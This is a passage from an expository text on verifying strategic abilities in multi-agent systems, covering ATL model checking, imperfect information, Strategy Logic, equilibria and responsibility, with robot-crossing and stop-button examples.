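*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can be polynomial in the size of the full model but not in the size of the description the checker receives. All these figures assume that every agent sees the whole state, and they change when agents observe only part of it.

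These are worst cases, and checkers often do much better by not listing the states one by one. They can store a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph of a Boolean function, and compute Pre, union and intersection on the diagrams. SMV, the program that found the fault in the Gigamax protocol, typically works this way.

How well the compression works can depend on the order chosen for the variables. Jamroga and Penczek give the example of a function that is true when x₁ and x₂ are both true, or x₃ and x₄ are, and so on. With twenty such pairs, a diagram that keeps each pair together has 40 nodes. If all the odd-numbered variables come first, it has about two million. When a checker runs out of memory, the cause may therefore be a bad variable order rather than a hard problem.

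### Mocha, MCMAS and VITAMIN

Mocha takes a model written in Reactive Modules, a language of guarded commands, and an ATL formula, and checks the formula using decision diagrams. In theory the loops return every state where the formula is true, but van der Hoek and colleagues note that practical checkers test only the initial states. The user then learns whether the formula is true at w, but not that robot 1 could also guarantee the goal from d2.

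MCMAS has its own modelling language, ISPL, and also works with compact descriptions. A paper by He and colleagues associates it with memoryless strategies for agents that may not see the whole state. MCMAS reports whether each formula is true in the model, and an extension by Catta and colleagues also returns the coalitions that can achieve a goal.

Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, describe MCMAS as one of the most widely used checkers for strategic properties, but they find it hard to install and hard to extend with new logics or kinds of model. They built VITAMIN as an alternative but published no speed comparison with the older programs. Experts can upload one file with the model and another with the formula. Other users answer questions about the agents, the states, and the moves available in each state, and then enter a formula. In their example, the model has two agents,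 three possible actions, and four states, and VITAMIN confirms that the agents can together reach state S3.

VITAMIN is meant to choose a method to suit the size of the model. For example, Ferrando and Malvone suggest listing the states explicitly when there are fewer than fifty, using a compressed representation for up to a hundred, and simplifying the model beyond that. Users can enter a model without knowing the theory, but they still need the right formula, which some researchers now use language models to write. Before the check, VITAMIN draws the model as a graph for the user to inspect. Someone who knows the real railway might then notice that the train in the model has no move for passing a signal at danger.

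## What if the agents cannot see the whole state?

So far, a strategy could prescribe a different move in every state, which assumes each agent always knows the current state. Real agents see only what their sensors, logs and messages show them. A guarantee proved under full observation may therefore not hold, because the agents may lack the information they need to follow the strategy.

Jamroga illustrates this with a bank vault, an example due to Schobbens. Every morning a guard sets the vault's code, which is a single digit, 0 or 1, to keep the model small. Later a robber enters a digit. The right digit opens the vault and the wrong one sets off an alarm. By ATL's definition, the robber can open the vault whatever the guard does. The strategy is to enter 0 in the state where the code is 0 and 1 in the state where it is 1, but nobody can follow it without knowing the code.

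The definition of a strategy has to change, because putting a knowledge operator in front of the formula doesn't help. Before the guard sets the code, the robber knows exactly which state the system is in, so "the robber knows that ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open" is also true.

### Uniform strategies

For each agent a, the model now includes a relation q ~ₐ q′, which means that a cannot tell state q from state q′. The agent must have the same moves in both, since a different choice of moves would give the difference away. A strategy is uniform if it picks the same move in situations the agent cannot tell apart:

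- Without memory, the strategy picks the same move in q and q′ whenever q ~ₐ q′.
- With memory, it picks the same move after any two histories that look alike to the agent. Two histories look alike if they have the same length and their states look alike at every step.

Each member of a coalition must follow a uniform strategy based on its own observations. Members do not share what they see unless the model includes moves for sending messages. Agents outside the coalition can still do anything.

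Every uniform strategy is also a strategy in the earlier sense. So if a coalition cannot enforce a condition on runs when its members see the whole state, it cannot enforce that condition when they see less.

### The crossing with poor sensors

Suppose each robot knows only whether it has crossed and whether there has been a collision. Robot 1 then cannot tell w from d2, or d1 from b. Robot 2 cannot tell w from d1, or d2 from b.

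Robot 1 can still avoid a crash by always waiting, which requires no information. The pair can more easily lose the ability to get both robots across. Without memory, each robot must choose a single action to repeat until it has crossed.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Run from w |
|---|---|---|
| go | go | w, c, c, … |
| go | wait | w, d1, d1, … |
| wait | go | w, d2, d2, … |
| wait | wait | w, w, w, … |

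No run reaches b, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F(done1 ∧ done2) is false at w. The old strategy had robot 2 wait in w and go in d1, but robot 2 can no longer tell these states apart.

With memory, the formula is true again. Robot 1 goes at once, and robot 2 waits one step and then goes, giving the run w, d1, b. Memory never helped with an ATL goal under full observation, but it does here. Robot 2 never sees that robot 1 is across, so it relies on robot 1 to follow the plan and on a shared clock. The agents have this clock because histories of different lengths never look alike, which lets every agent count steps perfectly. If robot 1 started one step late, the two would collide.

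Robot 2 could use a camera instead of memory. If the camera showed whether robot 1 was across, robot 2 could wait in w and go in d1 as before.

With poor sensors, ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ also no longer matches the CTL quantifier ∃. The run w, d1, b exists, so ∃F(done1 ∧ done2) is true at w, yet without memory even the coalition of all agents cannot enforce the goal. Jamroga adds in a footnote that the two match again for F if a strategy only has to work from the actual state. That is right for agents with memory, which can follow any run by counting steps, but the crossing is a counterexample for agents without memory.

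### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one it is

An agent may have a winning uniform strategy and not know it. Three claims about agent a and a condition ψ are easy to confuse:

1. **A strategy exists.** Some uniform strategy of a enforces ψ from the actual state.
2. **The agent knows that one exists.** In every state a considers possible, some uniform strategy enforces ψ, but it may be a different strategy in each.
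3. **The agent knows which one it is.** A single uniform strategy enforces ψ from every state a considers possible.

The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, because the actual state is always among those the agent considers possible. Neither implication can be reversed.

| Agent and goal | Exists | Knows that | Knows which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 in w: get across | no | no | no |
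| Robot 1 in d2: get across | yes | no | no |
| Doctor: cure the patient in one step | yes | yes | no |
| Robot 1 in w: never crash | yes | yes | yes |

In d2, robot 1 could cross safely by going, but it cannot rule out that the system is still in w, where it has no winning strategy. Jamroga gives the example of a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit two diseases, each with its own treatment. The doctor knows that one of the treatments will work but not which one. Jamroga compares this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how". The doctor can also order a blood test, and a doctor who remembers the result knows how to cure the patient eventually.

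Logicians call the first claim the objective reading of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ and the third the subjective reading. For a coalition, the usual subjective reading requires one joint strategy that works from every state that at least one member considers possible.

### Which reading does a safety case need?

Whether a safety case needs the objective or the subjective reading depends on who chooses the strategy and when. If an engineer installs the controller and the system always starts in state w, the objective reading at w is enough, because the controller only has to follow its instructions. If the agent has to choose the strategy itself, or might be switched on in an unknown state, the safety case needs the subjective reading.

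Suppose a control room has two stop buttons, only one of them works, and which one depends on a power line that the operator cannot see. If there is time to press only one, the operator can stop the machine on the objective reading, because one of the buttons works, but not on the subjective reading, because the operator doesn't know which. An operator in an emergency has to choose, so the stop-button formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped needs the subjective reading. That reading can be too strict for an operator with a good memory, because the definition treats each state separately and ignores what the operator learned earlier.

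For threats, the objective reading is more cautious than the subjective one. Once the guard has set the code, the robber does not know how to open the vault, so ¬⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true on the subjective reading. It is false on the objective reading, since one of the two digits works. Before the guard sets the code, the formula is true even on the objective reading, although a robber who guesses may well get in. The old definition with full observation is the safest of the three here, because it also covers an intruder who guesses right or gets a tip-off.

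An agent may also be unable to tell whether it has succeeded. When Alur and colleagues considered partial observation in 2002, they allowed ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ only if every member of A can observe every label in ψ, because they thought it made no sense to require an agent to reach p if it cannot observe p. Their rule would exclude the formula about getting both robots across, since neither robot can see whether the other has crossed.

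Later definitions allow such formulas, so a coalition can guarantee a goal without ever finding out that it has done so. That could be dangerous if a technician is waiting for the machine to stop before climbing in. In that case, the engineer should prove ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F K stopped, where K means "the operator knows that".

### Who has to know a joint plan?

A group can know that a joint plan works in several ways, which differ in the states from which the plan has to succeed.

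- **Distributed knowledge:** the plan works from every state that no member can rule out. The members could identify it by pooling what they know.
- **Everyone's knowledge:** the plan works from every state that at least one member considers possible. Each member can identify it alone.
- **Common knowledge:** the plan works from every state that a chain of such confusions connects to the actual one. Everyone knows that it works, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

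If the robots pooled what they know in state w of the crossing, they could rule out every other state, so a plan would only have to work from w. For every robot to know that the plan works, the plan must also work from d1 and d2. For this to be common knowledge, it must work from b too, because robot 1 considers d2 possible, and in d2 robot 2 would consider b possible.

The plan "robot 1 goes at once, robot 2 waits one step and then goes" works from all four states, so the robots have common knowledge that it works. The same is true of the mirror-image plan, in which robot 2 goes first, so they still need to choose one. Jamroga points out that common knowledge makes this easy, because the members only have to agree beforehand on a ranking of all joint strategies and then always follow the highest-ranked one that works. Without common knowledge, one member might pick a plan that another cannot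 recognise as winning.

Distributed knowledge matters most for collusion. In a three-digit version of another of Jamroga's examples, a safe opens if three agents each send the correct digit of a binary code at the same moment, and any wrong digit sets off an alarm. Agent 1 knows the first digit, agent 3 knows the third, and each knows whether the second digit matches theirs. Agent 2 knows only whether its own digit, the second, matches each of the others.

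A winning joint strategy exists, but no agent can identify it alone. So the statement that the three cannot open the safe is true on the usual subjective reading. But agents 1 and 2 can work out the whole code together, and agent 2 needs only one bit from agent 1 to send the right digit. An engineer who wants to rule out collusion should assume that the coalition's members pool their observations. Jamroga reports that a coalition whose members share everything as they go can be treated as a single agent, which also makes checking easier.

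### Why the usual loop fails

The until loop from the previous section builds a strategy one state at a time. But when an agent cannot see the whole state, its choice in one state also fixes its choice in every other state that looks the same to it.

For the goal of getting both robots across, the loop adds d1 and then w, as it did under full observation. Each step is correct on its own, but together they require robot 2 to go in d1 and wait in w. For robots without memory, the loop would therefore wrongly mark the formula as true at w.

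The equation that the loop solves fails for the same reason. From w the pair can force the system into d1, and from d1 they have a strategy that reaches the goal, but they have no single memoryless strategy that does both. On the subjective reading, the equation can also fail in the opposite direction. Jamroga describes a man in a pub who knows how to get home to his wife but will be too confused after drinking to be sure that she hasn't left him. He knows at the start that his plan will succeed, but halfway through he would no longer be able to tell.

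A machine that restarts in the middle of a task has the same problem. For such cases, Jamroga defines a stronger ability, in which the agents can work out a winning strategy from scratch at every step. The loop works again for this ability if we change it to add a state only when a single choice of moves succeeds from every state that some member considers possible. This makes the search for a strategy tractable for small coalitions.

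The two robots fail the stronger test even if they have memory. The loop starts from {b} and adds nothing, because in d1 robot 2 cannot rule out w, and no moves lead from w to b in one step. If robot 2 made a new plan at every step, each plan would begin with "wait one step", so the robot would never go.

### With unlimited memory, no program can check every formula

If agents see only part of the state and remember the whole history, ATL model checking is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, based on an unpublished result by Yannakakis. Dima and Țiplea gave a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

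The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers with an endless tape. Dima and Țiplea turn any such machine into a finite model with three agents. In that model, agents 1 and 2 can enforce G ok exactly when the machine runs forever. No program can determine for every machine whether it runs forever, so no program can check this formula in every model.

Jamroga explains that a finite model can represent an endless tape by spreading it over the different runs. Agent 3 creates new branches whenever the machine needs more tape, and the branches after a given number of steps together describe the machine at one moment. Agents 1 and 2 simulate the machine's next step, with agent 1 handling the tape to the left of the reading head and agent 2 the tape to the right. Neither can tell all the branches apart, so uniformity forces their moves in different branches to fit together.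 Agents 1 and 2 can keep "ok" true forever only by simulating an endless computation without a mistake.

The result is less damaging in practice than it sounds. A program could try every strategy that needs one bit of memory, then every strategy that needs two bits, and so on, and would eventually find any winning strategy that needs only finite memory. If finite memory were always enough, this search would identify every machine that runs forever. Running the machines would identify those that halt, so the two methods together would decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible. Some of these guarantees must therefore require unlimited memory, and no real robot could deliver them. But an engineer whose search has found nothing so far cannot tell whether allowing more memory would help.

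The problem is decidable in some important cases. For a coalition of one agent it is EXPTIME-complete, since a checker can track the set of states that the agent considers possible. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that it is also decidable under hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything that those below it see. The two robots don't qualify, because each sees something that the other doesn't. With the camera, robot 2 would see everything, so the robots would qualify.

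### What a check costs without memory

The problem is always decidable for memoryless strategies. A program can guess a uniform strategy, delete the moves that the strategy does not use, and check with ordinary CTL methods whether every remaining run satisfies the condition. Schobbens showed that finding the right strategy is NP-hard.

One version of the proof that Jamroga presents turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to choose truth values for some variables so that every clause in a list, such as "x or not y", is true. In the game, an opponent picks a clause, then the agent picks a variable in it, then declares that variable true or false. The agent wins if the declaration makes the clause true. When the agent declares x, it can't tell which clause the opponent picked, so a uniform strategy has to give x the same value every time. The agent therefore has a winning uniform strategy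 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

When one claim about ability contains another, the program must answer several such questions in turn. Checking ATL is then Δ₂ᴾ-complete for a model that lists every state and transition. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions. If the agents can see the whole state, the same check takes linear time.

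Adding operators for knowledge does not raise this complexity. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) shows that it also stays the same if formulas can describe giving moves to agents or taking them away. In the paper's example, two care robots cannot deliver a man's medicine because a drawer is stuck. A formula can express that the robots know they could deliver it if the second robot also learned to open drawers.

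As with full observation, the cost depends on how compactly the input describes the model.

| What the input contains | Cost of checking ATL without memory |
|---|---|
| Every state and every transition | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Every local state of each agent | PSPACE-complete |
| Boolean variables and formulas only | P^NEXP-complete |

In the second row, a strategy is still a short table with one move for each local state. In the third, each agent's observations are combinations of variables, so the strategy table can be exponentially long.

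The entry in the third row is new. In 2015, Huang, Chen and Su reported that this problem was complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. He et al. later found errors in both halves of the proof. The 2015 paper used a formula about a single step to show that the problem is at least as hard as any in NEXP, but checking such formulas is only PSPACE-complete. To show that the problem is in NEXP, the paper relied on a computation that switches many times between "there is" and "for all", which NEXP is not known to allow.

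The corrected class, P^NEXP, contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NEXP questions. As with Δ₂ᴾ, the extra power is needed for formulas that contain several claims about ability. The correction will hardly change how long a checker takes, since it already had to handle exponentially long strategies.

He and colleagues also found that the choice of reading affects the computational complexity. For formulas about a single step, the objective reading is PSPACE-complete, because only the moves in the current state matter. The subjective reading is P^NEXP-complete even for these formulas, because one strategy has to work in all the states the members consider possible, and there can be exponentially many.

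### Checks with one-sided answers

Two easier checks can often settle whether a coalition with partial observation and memory can enforce a condition. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) lists both among existing ways to work around the undecidability of this problem.

- Check the formula as if the agents saw everything. This only adds strategies, so a "no" is conclusive.
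- Check it with limited memory. This only removes strategies, so a "yes" is conclusive.

For the goal of getting both robots across, the first check gives "yes" and a check without memory gives "no", so neither result is conclusive. With one bit of memory, robot 2 can record whether it has already waited a step, and the answer is a conclusive "yes". Jamroga and colleagues describe related methods that use "unknown" as a third truth value, which an engineer should not treat as a pass.

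Ferrando and Malvone combine model checking with monitoring. Their program finds parts of the model where the agents see everything, checks what it can there, and leaves the rest of the formula to a monitor that watches the running system. A run that reaches the goal shows that all the agents together can reach it, and a run that fails to reach it shows that the goal is not inevitable. Neither result shows what a smaller coalition can guarantee.

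A "no" can also be misleading because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the standard definition restricts only the coalition's members, while everyone else may act as if they saw and remembered everything. A "yes" is therefore conclusive, but a "no" may be due to opponents far more capable than the real ones. They propose specifying in the model what each agent can see and remember, and applying those limits to opponents as well.

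At the crossing, limiting what robot 2 can see and remember can make ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1 true at w, where it was false before. Suppose robot 2 has poor sensors and no memory, so that until it has crossed it either always goes or always waits. Robot 1 can then get across by waiting one step and going at the next, because robot 2 will either have crossed already or still be waiting. A software update that let robot 2 count steps would make the formula false again, because robot 2 could also wait one step and go at the next, and the two would collide.

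## Can several guarantees hold together?

Suppose a machine starts with its power switch on. In each step, agent a can leave the machine on or turn it off, and once off, it stays off. The formula

⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(on ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F off)

means that a can keep the machine on forever and, at every step, still be able to turn it off. In ATL this is true. Agent a leaves the switch alone, and at every step it could still turn the machine off, because the inner ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ lets a drop its first strategy and pick another. But no single strategy both keeps the machine on forever and turns it off.

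### When agents commit to a strategy

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga compare ATL's revocable strategies to intentions, which an agent may abandon as soon as it has another choice to make. In their irrevocable version of ATL, a strategy is a commitment. Once the outer operator fixes a strategy for a, a's other moves disappear from the model, and the inner formula must be true in what remains. If a commits to leaving the machine on, a has no move left that turns the machine off, so the switch formula is false.

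Memory matters here even when agents see the whole state. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(on ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F off) means that a can have the machine on in the next step and still be able to turn it off. An agent with memory can commit to leaving the machine on for one step and then turning it off. A memoryless agent can't, because it must choose the same action whenever the machine is in the same state, so it turns the machine off at once or never.

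For an emergency stop, the right reading depends on who holds the switch. A human operator who has decided to keep the machine running can change their mind, so revocable strategies are appropriate. A controller cannot depart from its strategy, because its program is the strategy. If an engineer proves the switch formula and then installs "leave the machine on", the controller will never stop the machine. The pattern for a standing ability, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, has the same truth value on both readings, because the empty coalition doesn't commit anyone to anything.

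One agent's commitment can also give abilities to others. At the crossing, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1 means that robot 2 can act so that robot 1 is always able to get across. In ATL this is false at w, because the inner operator releases robot 2 from its strategy, and robot 1 would have to succeed whatever robot 2 did. With irrevocable strategies it is true, because robot 2 can commit to waiting in w and going in d1, and robot 1 can then cross whenever it chooses.

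The formula ⟨⟨machine⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped is ambiguous in the same way. With irrevocable strategies, it means that some program for the machine would always leave the operator able to stop the machine. In ATL, it requires that the operator be able to stop the machine even if the machine abandons that program and resists.

*Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) gives the writer of the formula more control. Its operator ⟨·A·⟩ gives the members of A new strategies and leaves everyone else's earlier strategies in force. Another operator releases agents from their strategies. The three logics evaluate the two examples differently. The last column uses ⟨· ·⟩ in place of ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩.

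| Formula | ATL | Irrevocable ATL | Strategy contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(on ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F off) | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1, at w | false | true | true |

With contexts, agent a may still change its own plan, but robot 2 must keep its plan when robot 1 makes a choice. We can also hold a to its plan by writing ⟨·∅·⟩F off inside the switch formula, which makes that formula false.

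Laroussinie and Markey's own example is a server that controls access to a shared resource:

⟨·server·⟩G(exclusive ∧ ⟨·client 1·⟩F access1 ∧ … ∧ ⟨·client n·⟩F accessn).

Here "exclusive" means that no two clients have access at once. The server must have one policy that ensures this and always leaves each client a way to get access. ATL has no good way to express this requirement. The formula ⟨⟨client 1⟩⟩F access1 would require client 1 to be able to get access whatever the server did, and ⟨⟨server, client 1⟩⟩F access1 would let the server abandon the policy that keeps access exclusive.

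### Strategy Logic

Instead of fixing a rule about when strategies lapse, we can give each strategy a name and write down who follows it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced Strategy Logic in 2007 for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, generalised it to any number of agents who move simultaneously. Their version adds three elements to LTL, written here with the usual quantifier signs:

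- ∃x: there is a strategy x such that …
- ∀x: for every strategy x, …
- (a, x): agent a follows strategy x.

In a system with agents a, b and c, the ATL formula ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩G¬fail becomes

∃x ∃y ∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) G¬fail.

The two readings of the switch formula are now written differently. The revocable reading is ∃x (a, x) G(on ∧ ∃y (a, y) F off), where a switches from x to y. The irrevocable reading is ∃x (a, x) G(on ∧ F off), where a follows x throughout.

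Strategy Logic can also make two agents follow the same strategy. At the crossing, ∃x (1, x)(2, x) F(done1 ∧ done2) means that some program gets both robots across if we install identical copies of it. This is false at w because both copies receive the same history and so make the same move. If the program ever has the robots go while in w, they collide, and otherwise they wait forever. ATL can express only that some pair of programs, possibly different, gets both robots across, which is true at w.

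The order of the quantifiers determines who may adapt to whom. The false claim that robot 1 can guarantee its own crossing is ∃x ∀y (1, x)(2, y) F done1. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∀y ∃x (1, x)(2, y) F done1, the true claim that robot 2 cannot prevent robot 1 from crossing.

### The ship and the pirate

*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains agents to satisfy Strategy Logic formulas. It illustrates the order of quantifiers with an example in which a ship starts at b and tries to reach h, while a pirate starts at e.

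| g | h (goal) | i |
|---|---|---|
| d | e (pirate) | f |
| a | b (ship) | c |

The ship and the pirate can each stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, but neither can move between b and e or between e and h. The ship therefore has to pass through d or f. Each sees only its own position. Let ψ mean that the ship eventually reaches h and is never in the same cell as the pirate.

The formula ∃y ∀x (pirate, x)(ship, y) ψ means that the ship has one plan that is safe against every pirate strategy. It is false, because for any route the ship plans, some pirate strategy intercepts it at d or f. The formula ∀x ∃y (pirate, x)(ship, y) ψ means that for each pirate strategy the ship has some safe plan. This is true if the pirate's only strategies are waiting at d and waiting at f, since the ship can take the other side.

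If the pirate may use any strategy, both formulas are false. The pirate can reach h in three steps, while the ship needs four, so a pirate that goes to h and stays there defeats every ship strategy. Rafieioskouei and colleagues check the ∀∃ formula against only four pirate strategies, and none of these blocks h or waits at f. A single route, through c, f and i, is safe against all four, so these strategies don't distinguish the two quantifier orders. On that route the ship swaps cells with one of the pirates, but this doesn't count as an interception because ψ compares positions only at the end of each step.

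The ∀∃ order has a deeper problem. Against the two waiting pirates, the ship has to turn left or right without seeing where the pirate is, so it can choose correctly only if it knows the pirate's plan. The formula is true because each plan has a suitable reply, but the ship may have no way to find out which reply it needs.

Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017), in *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, identify an even stranger kind of foresight. Under the quantifiers ∀x ∃y, the move that strategy y prescribes now can depend on what strategy x would have done in a part of the game that the agents never reach. In their example, a strategy in one branch of a game copies the choice that another strategy would have made in a different branch, which the agents could not learn by observing play.

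Two restrictions limit what a replying strategy can depend on. "Elementary" dependence, from Mogavero and colleagues, lets it use only the moves that earlier strategies in the formula make along the current history. "Timeline" dependence also lets it use the past moves of strategies that come later in the formula. The original definition and the two restrictions give three different meanings. Under the restricted ones, a formula and its negation can both fail, because no suitable replying strategy exists for either. So an engineer who learns that "the agents can cause harm" fails under a restricted meaning can't conclude that its negation holds.

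Neither restriction helps with the crossing, because both let robot 1 reply to the other agent's move in the current step, which is all it needs. Only a robot with the fast sensor could reply in time, so for a robot without one, the engineer should prove the ∃∀ formula.

### One plan that protects every member

At w, the robots can together get across, and each can avoid a crash by itself. We might hope for a joint plan that does all of this, so that a robot which follows the plan is safe even if the other one doesn't. Enqvist and Goranko express such requirements by assigning a goal to each coalition:

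| Who follows the plan | What the plan must then guarantee |
|---|---|
| Both robots | F(done1 ∧ done2) |
| Robot 1, whatever robot 2 does | G¬crash |
| Robot 2, whatever robot 1 does | G¬crash |

In Strategy Logic, this becomes

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₁ ∀y₂ [(1, x₁)(2, x₂) F(done1 ∧ done2) ∧ (1, x₁)(2, y₂) G¬crash ∧ (1, y₁)(2, x₂) G¬crash].

The strategies x₁ and x₂ are the plan, and y₁ and y₂ are arbitrary departures from it. No such plan exists at w. For both robots to get across, one has to go in w while the other waits, and the robot that goes will crash if the other goes too. The three guarantees are therefore true separately but not together. They do hold together if robot 1 has the fast sensor, because the plan can then be that robot 1 goes only if robot 2 waits, and robot 2 waits until robot 1 is across.

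In one of Enqvist and Goranko's examples, Alice and Bob want to exchange the passwords to their servers, but neither wants to give a password away and get nothing back. Their joint goal is that both eventually have access to each other's servers. Alice's own goal is that whenever Bob has access to her server, she has access to his. Bob's own goal is that whenever Alice has access to his server, he has access to hers.

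Whether a plan exists depends on the available moves. If Alice and Bob can each only send their password or keep it, no plan exists, because at the first step where the plan has Alice send hers, Bob can keep his, and vice versa. If a third party collects both passwords and releases them together, a plan exists.

In another example, three sheep and three wolves have to cross a river in a boat for two, and wolves eat any sheep they outnumber. The well-known solution gets everyone across if all the animals cooperate. But if a sheep and a wolf are supposed to cross first and the wolf stays behind, two sheep are left with three wolves. Enqvist and Goranko conclude that no plan protects the sheep if all the animals choose their moves simultaneously, but that a plan exists if the wolves choose first in each round and the sheep can respond.

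A plan may have to take account of who broke it to protect the agents who still follow it. Different departures from the plan can lead to the same state but require different responses, so strategies in this logic can depend on past moves as well as past states. In a real system, the agents therefore need a reliable record of who did what.

### Opponents with goals of their own

All these protections must hold whatever the other agents do. Rational verification instead assumes that agents pursue known goals. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent an LTL goal that it either achieves or misses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent that misses its goal could achieve it by changing only its own strategy. Rational verification checks whether a condition holds in some equilibrium, or in every one.

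Suppose each robot's goal is to get across. If their strategies lead to a crash, robot 1 could have waited at that step, let robot 2 pass, and then crossed. If both wait forever, either could cross. If only one gets across, the other could follow. None of these outcomes is an equilibrium, so in every equilibrium both robots get across without a crash, which ATL's worst-case analysis could not establish.

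Despite this result, the robots may crash, because "robot 1 first" and "robot 2 first" are both equilibria and the robots may follow different ones. As with the ∀∃ order, each strategy in an equilibrium is a good reply to the other agents' whole strategies, which an agent may not know.

The engineer may also be wrong about the robots' goals, or may correctly identify a malicious one. Suppose robot 2 wants only to cause a crash. In one equilibrium, robot 1 never goes in w and robot 2 goes at once, after which robot 1 crosses. Robot 2 misses its goal but can't do any better. In fact, robot 1 gets across in every equilibrium, because it has a reply to each of robot 2's strategies that gets it across. But robot 2 loses nothing by waiting instead of going first, and if it waits, robot 1 waits forever. Enqvist and Goranko object to Nash equilibrium in win-or-lose games because an agent that is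 losing anyway has no reason to keep to its equilibrium strategy.

Some games have no equilibrium. Suppose that in the corridor, robot 1 wants to avoid a collision in the first step and robot 2 wants to cause one. Whatever sides they choose, one of them would rather have chosen the other side, so there is no equilibrium unless they can choose at random. Without an equilibrium, "every equilibrium avoids a collision" and "every equilibrium contains a collision" are both true. An engineer who checks a condition in every equilibrium should first check that an equilibrium exists.

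Gutierrez and colleagues also consider agents that can make binding agreements. Suppose that one agent controls p, another controls q, and both want p and q to be true forever. Keeping both variables false is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can achieve the goal alone. A set of strategies is in the core if no group of agents that all miss their goals has a joint strategy that guarantees all of those goals, whatever the other agents do. The equilibrium in this example is not in the core, because the two agents could agree to keep both variables true.

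The core is never empty. Suppose the agents start with any strategies, and whenever a group of losers can guarantee all its goals, it switches to strategies that do so. Its members then achieve their goals whatever anyone else does, so no agent switches twice. The process must therefore stop, which happens when no such group is left. In the corridor, neither robot can guarantee what it wants, so every outcome is in the core, and the core doesn't falsely imply that the robots will avoid a collision.

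If both robots at the crossing want to get across, the different assumptions give these results:

| Which runs count | Never a crash? | Do both always get across? |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | no | no |
| Nash equilibria | yes | yes |
| The core | yes | no |
| The strong core | yes | yes |

The core contains an outcome in which robot 1 crosses and robot 2 waits in d1 forever, even though robot 2 could easily cross from d1. This outcome is in the core because a change of plan counts only if it succeeds against everything robot 1 might do from the start, and robot 2 has no such strategy at w.

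Gutierrez and colleagues define the strong core to deal with cases like this. A group's new plan must succeed both if the others change nothing and against every response that still lets the original winners achieve their goals. Robot 2 can now plan to wait in w and go in d1. Robot 1 can get across only through d1, so it can't block this plan without missing its own goal.

The ordinary core and the strong core both assume that something outside the model makes agreements binding. The ordinary core also assumes that groups break away only when success is certain, so it may contain outcomes that a group willing to gamble would abandon. The strong core assumes that agents won't give up their own goals to punish others, but a vindictive or faulty agent might.

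An engineer can combine the approaches. It seems sensible to require G¬crash against any behaviour, since a crash is permanent, and to rely on assumptions about goals only to guarantee that the robots get across.

### What the richer logics cost

Checking most of these questions takes far more computation than checking ATL formulas. In the table, k-EXPTIME means time that is exponential k times over. Starting from 3, one exponential gives 2³ = 8, two give 2⁸ = 256, and three give 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

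| What the program checks | Cost |
|---|---|
| Irrevocable ATL without memory, with negation only on labels | NP-hard, at most Δ₂ᴾ |
| ATL\* | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic with one goal at a time | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Coalitional goal assignments | at most 2-EXPTIME |
| A condition on some or every outcome in the core | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| The same for the strong core | at most 3-EXPTIME |
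| ATL with strategy contexts, k nested strategy operators | k-EXPTIME-complete |
| Full Strategy Logic, or contexts with unlimited nesting | no fixed number of exponentials is enough |

The last row requires so much computation because Mogavero and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton that can become exponentially larger each time they eliminate a quantifier over strategies. Formulas with one goal at a time avoid this growth. For them, elementary dependence always gives the same answer as the original definition, so the checker can choose moves one step at a time instead of considering a whole strategy at once.

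As with ATL\*, checking time grows steeply with the size of the formula, but for a fixed Strategy Logic formula it is polynomial in the size of the model. The client-server formula nests only two strategy operators, so checking it is in the same complexity class as checking ATL\*. Laroussinie and Markey also show that checking formulas with strategy contexts takes only polynomial space if all strategies are memoryless, though this restriction would make agents that need memory appear less capable than they are.

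## Is an agent that could have prevented harm responsible for it?

After a crash, an investigator can look back along the run and ask which agents could have prevented it. Under a definition now common in AI research, an agent is counterfactually responsible for a harmful run if, at some point on it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided the harm whatever the others did. So agent a is responsible for a harmful run λ if and only if

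⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬harm is true at λ[i] for some i.

At the crossing, both robots are responsible for the run w, c, c, …, because each could have ruled out a crash at w by waiting. In the corridor, neither robot could guarantee that they would pick different sides, so neither is responsible for a collision.

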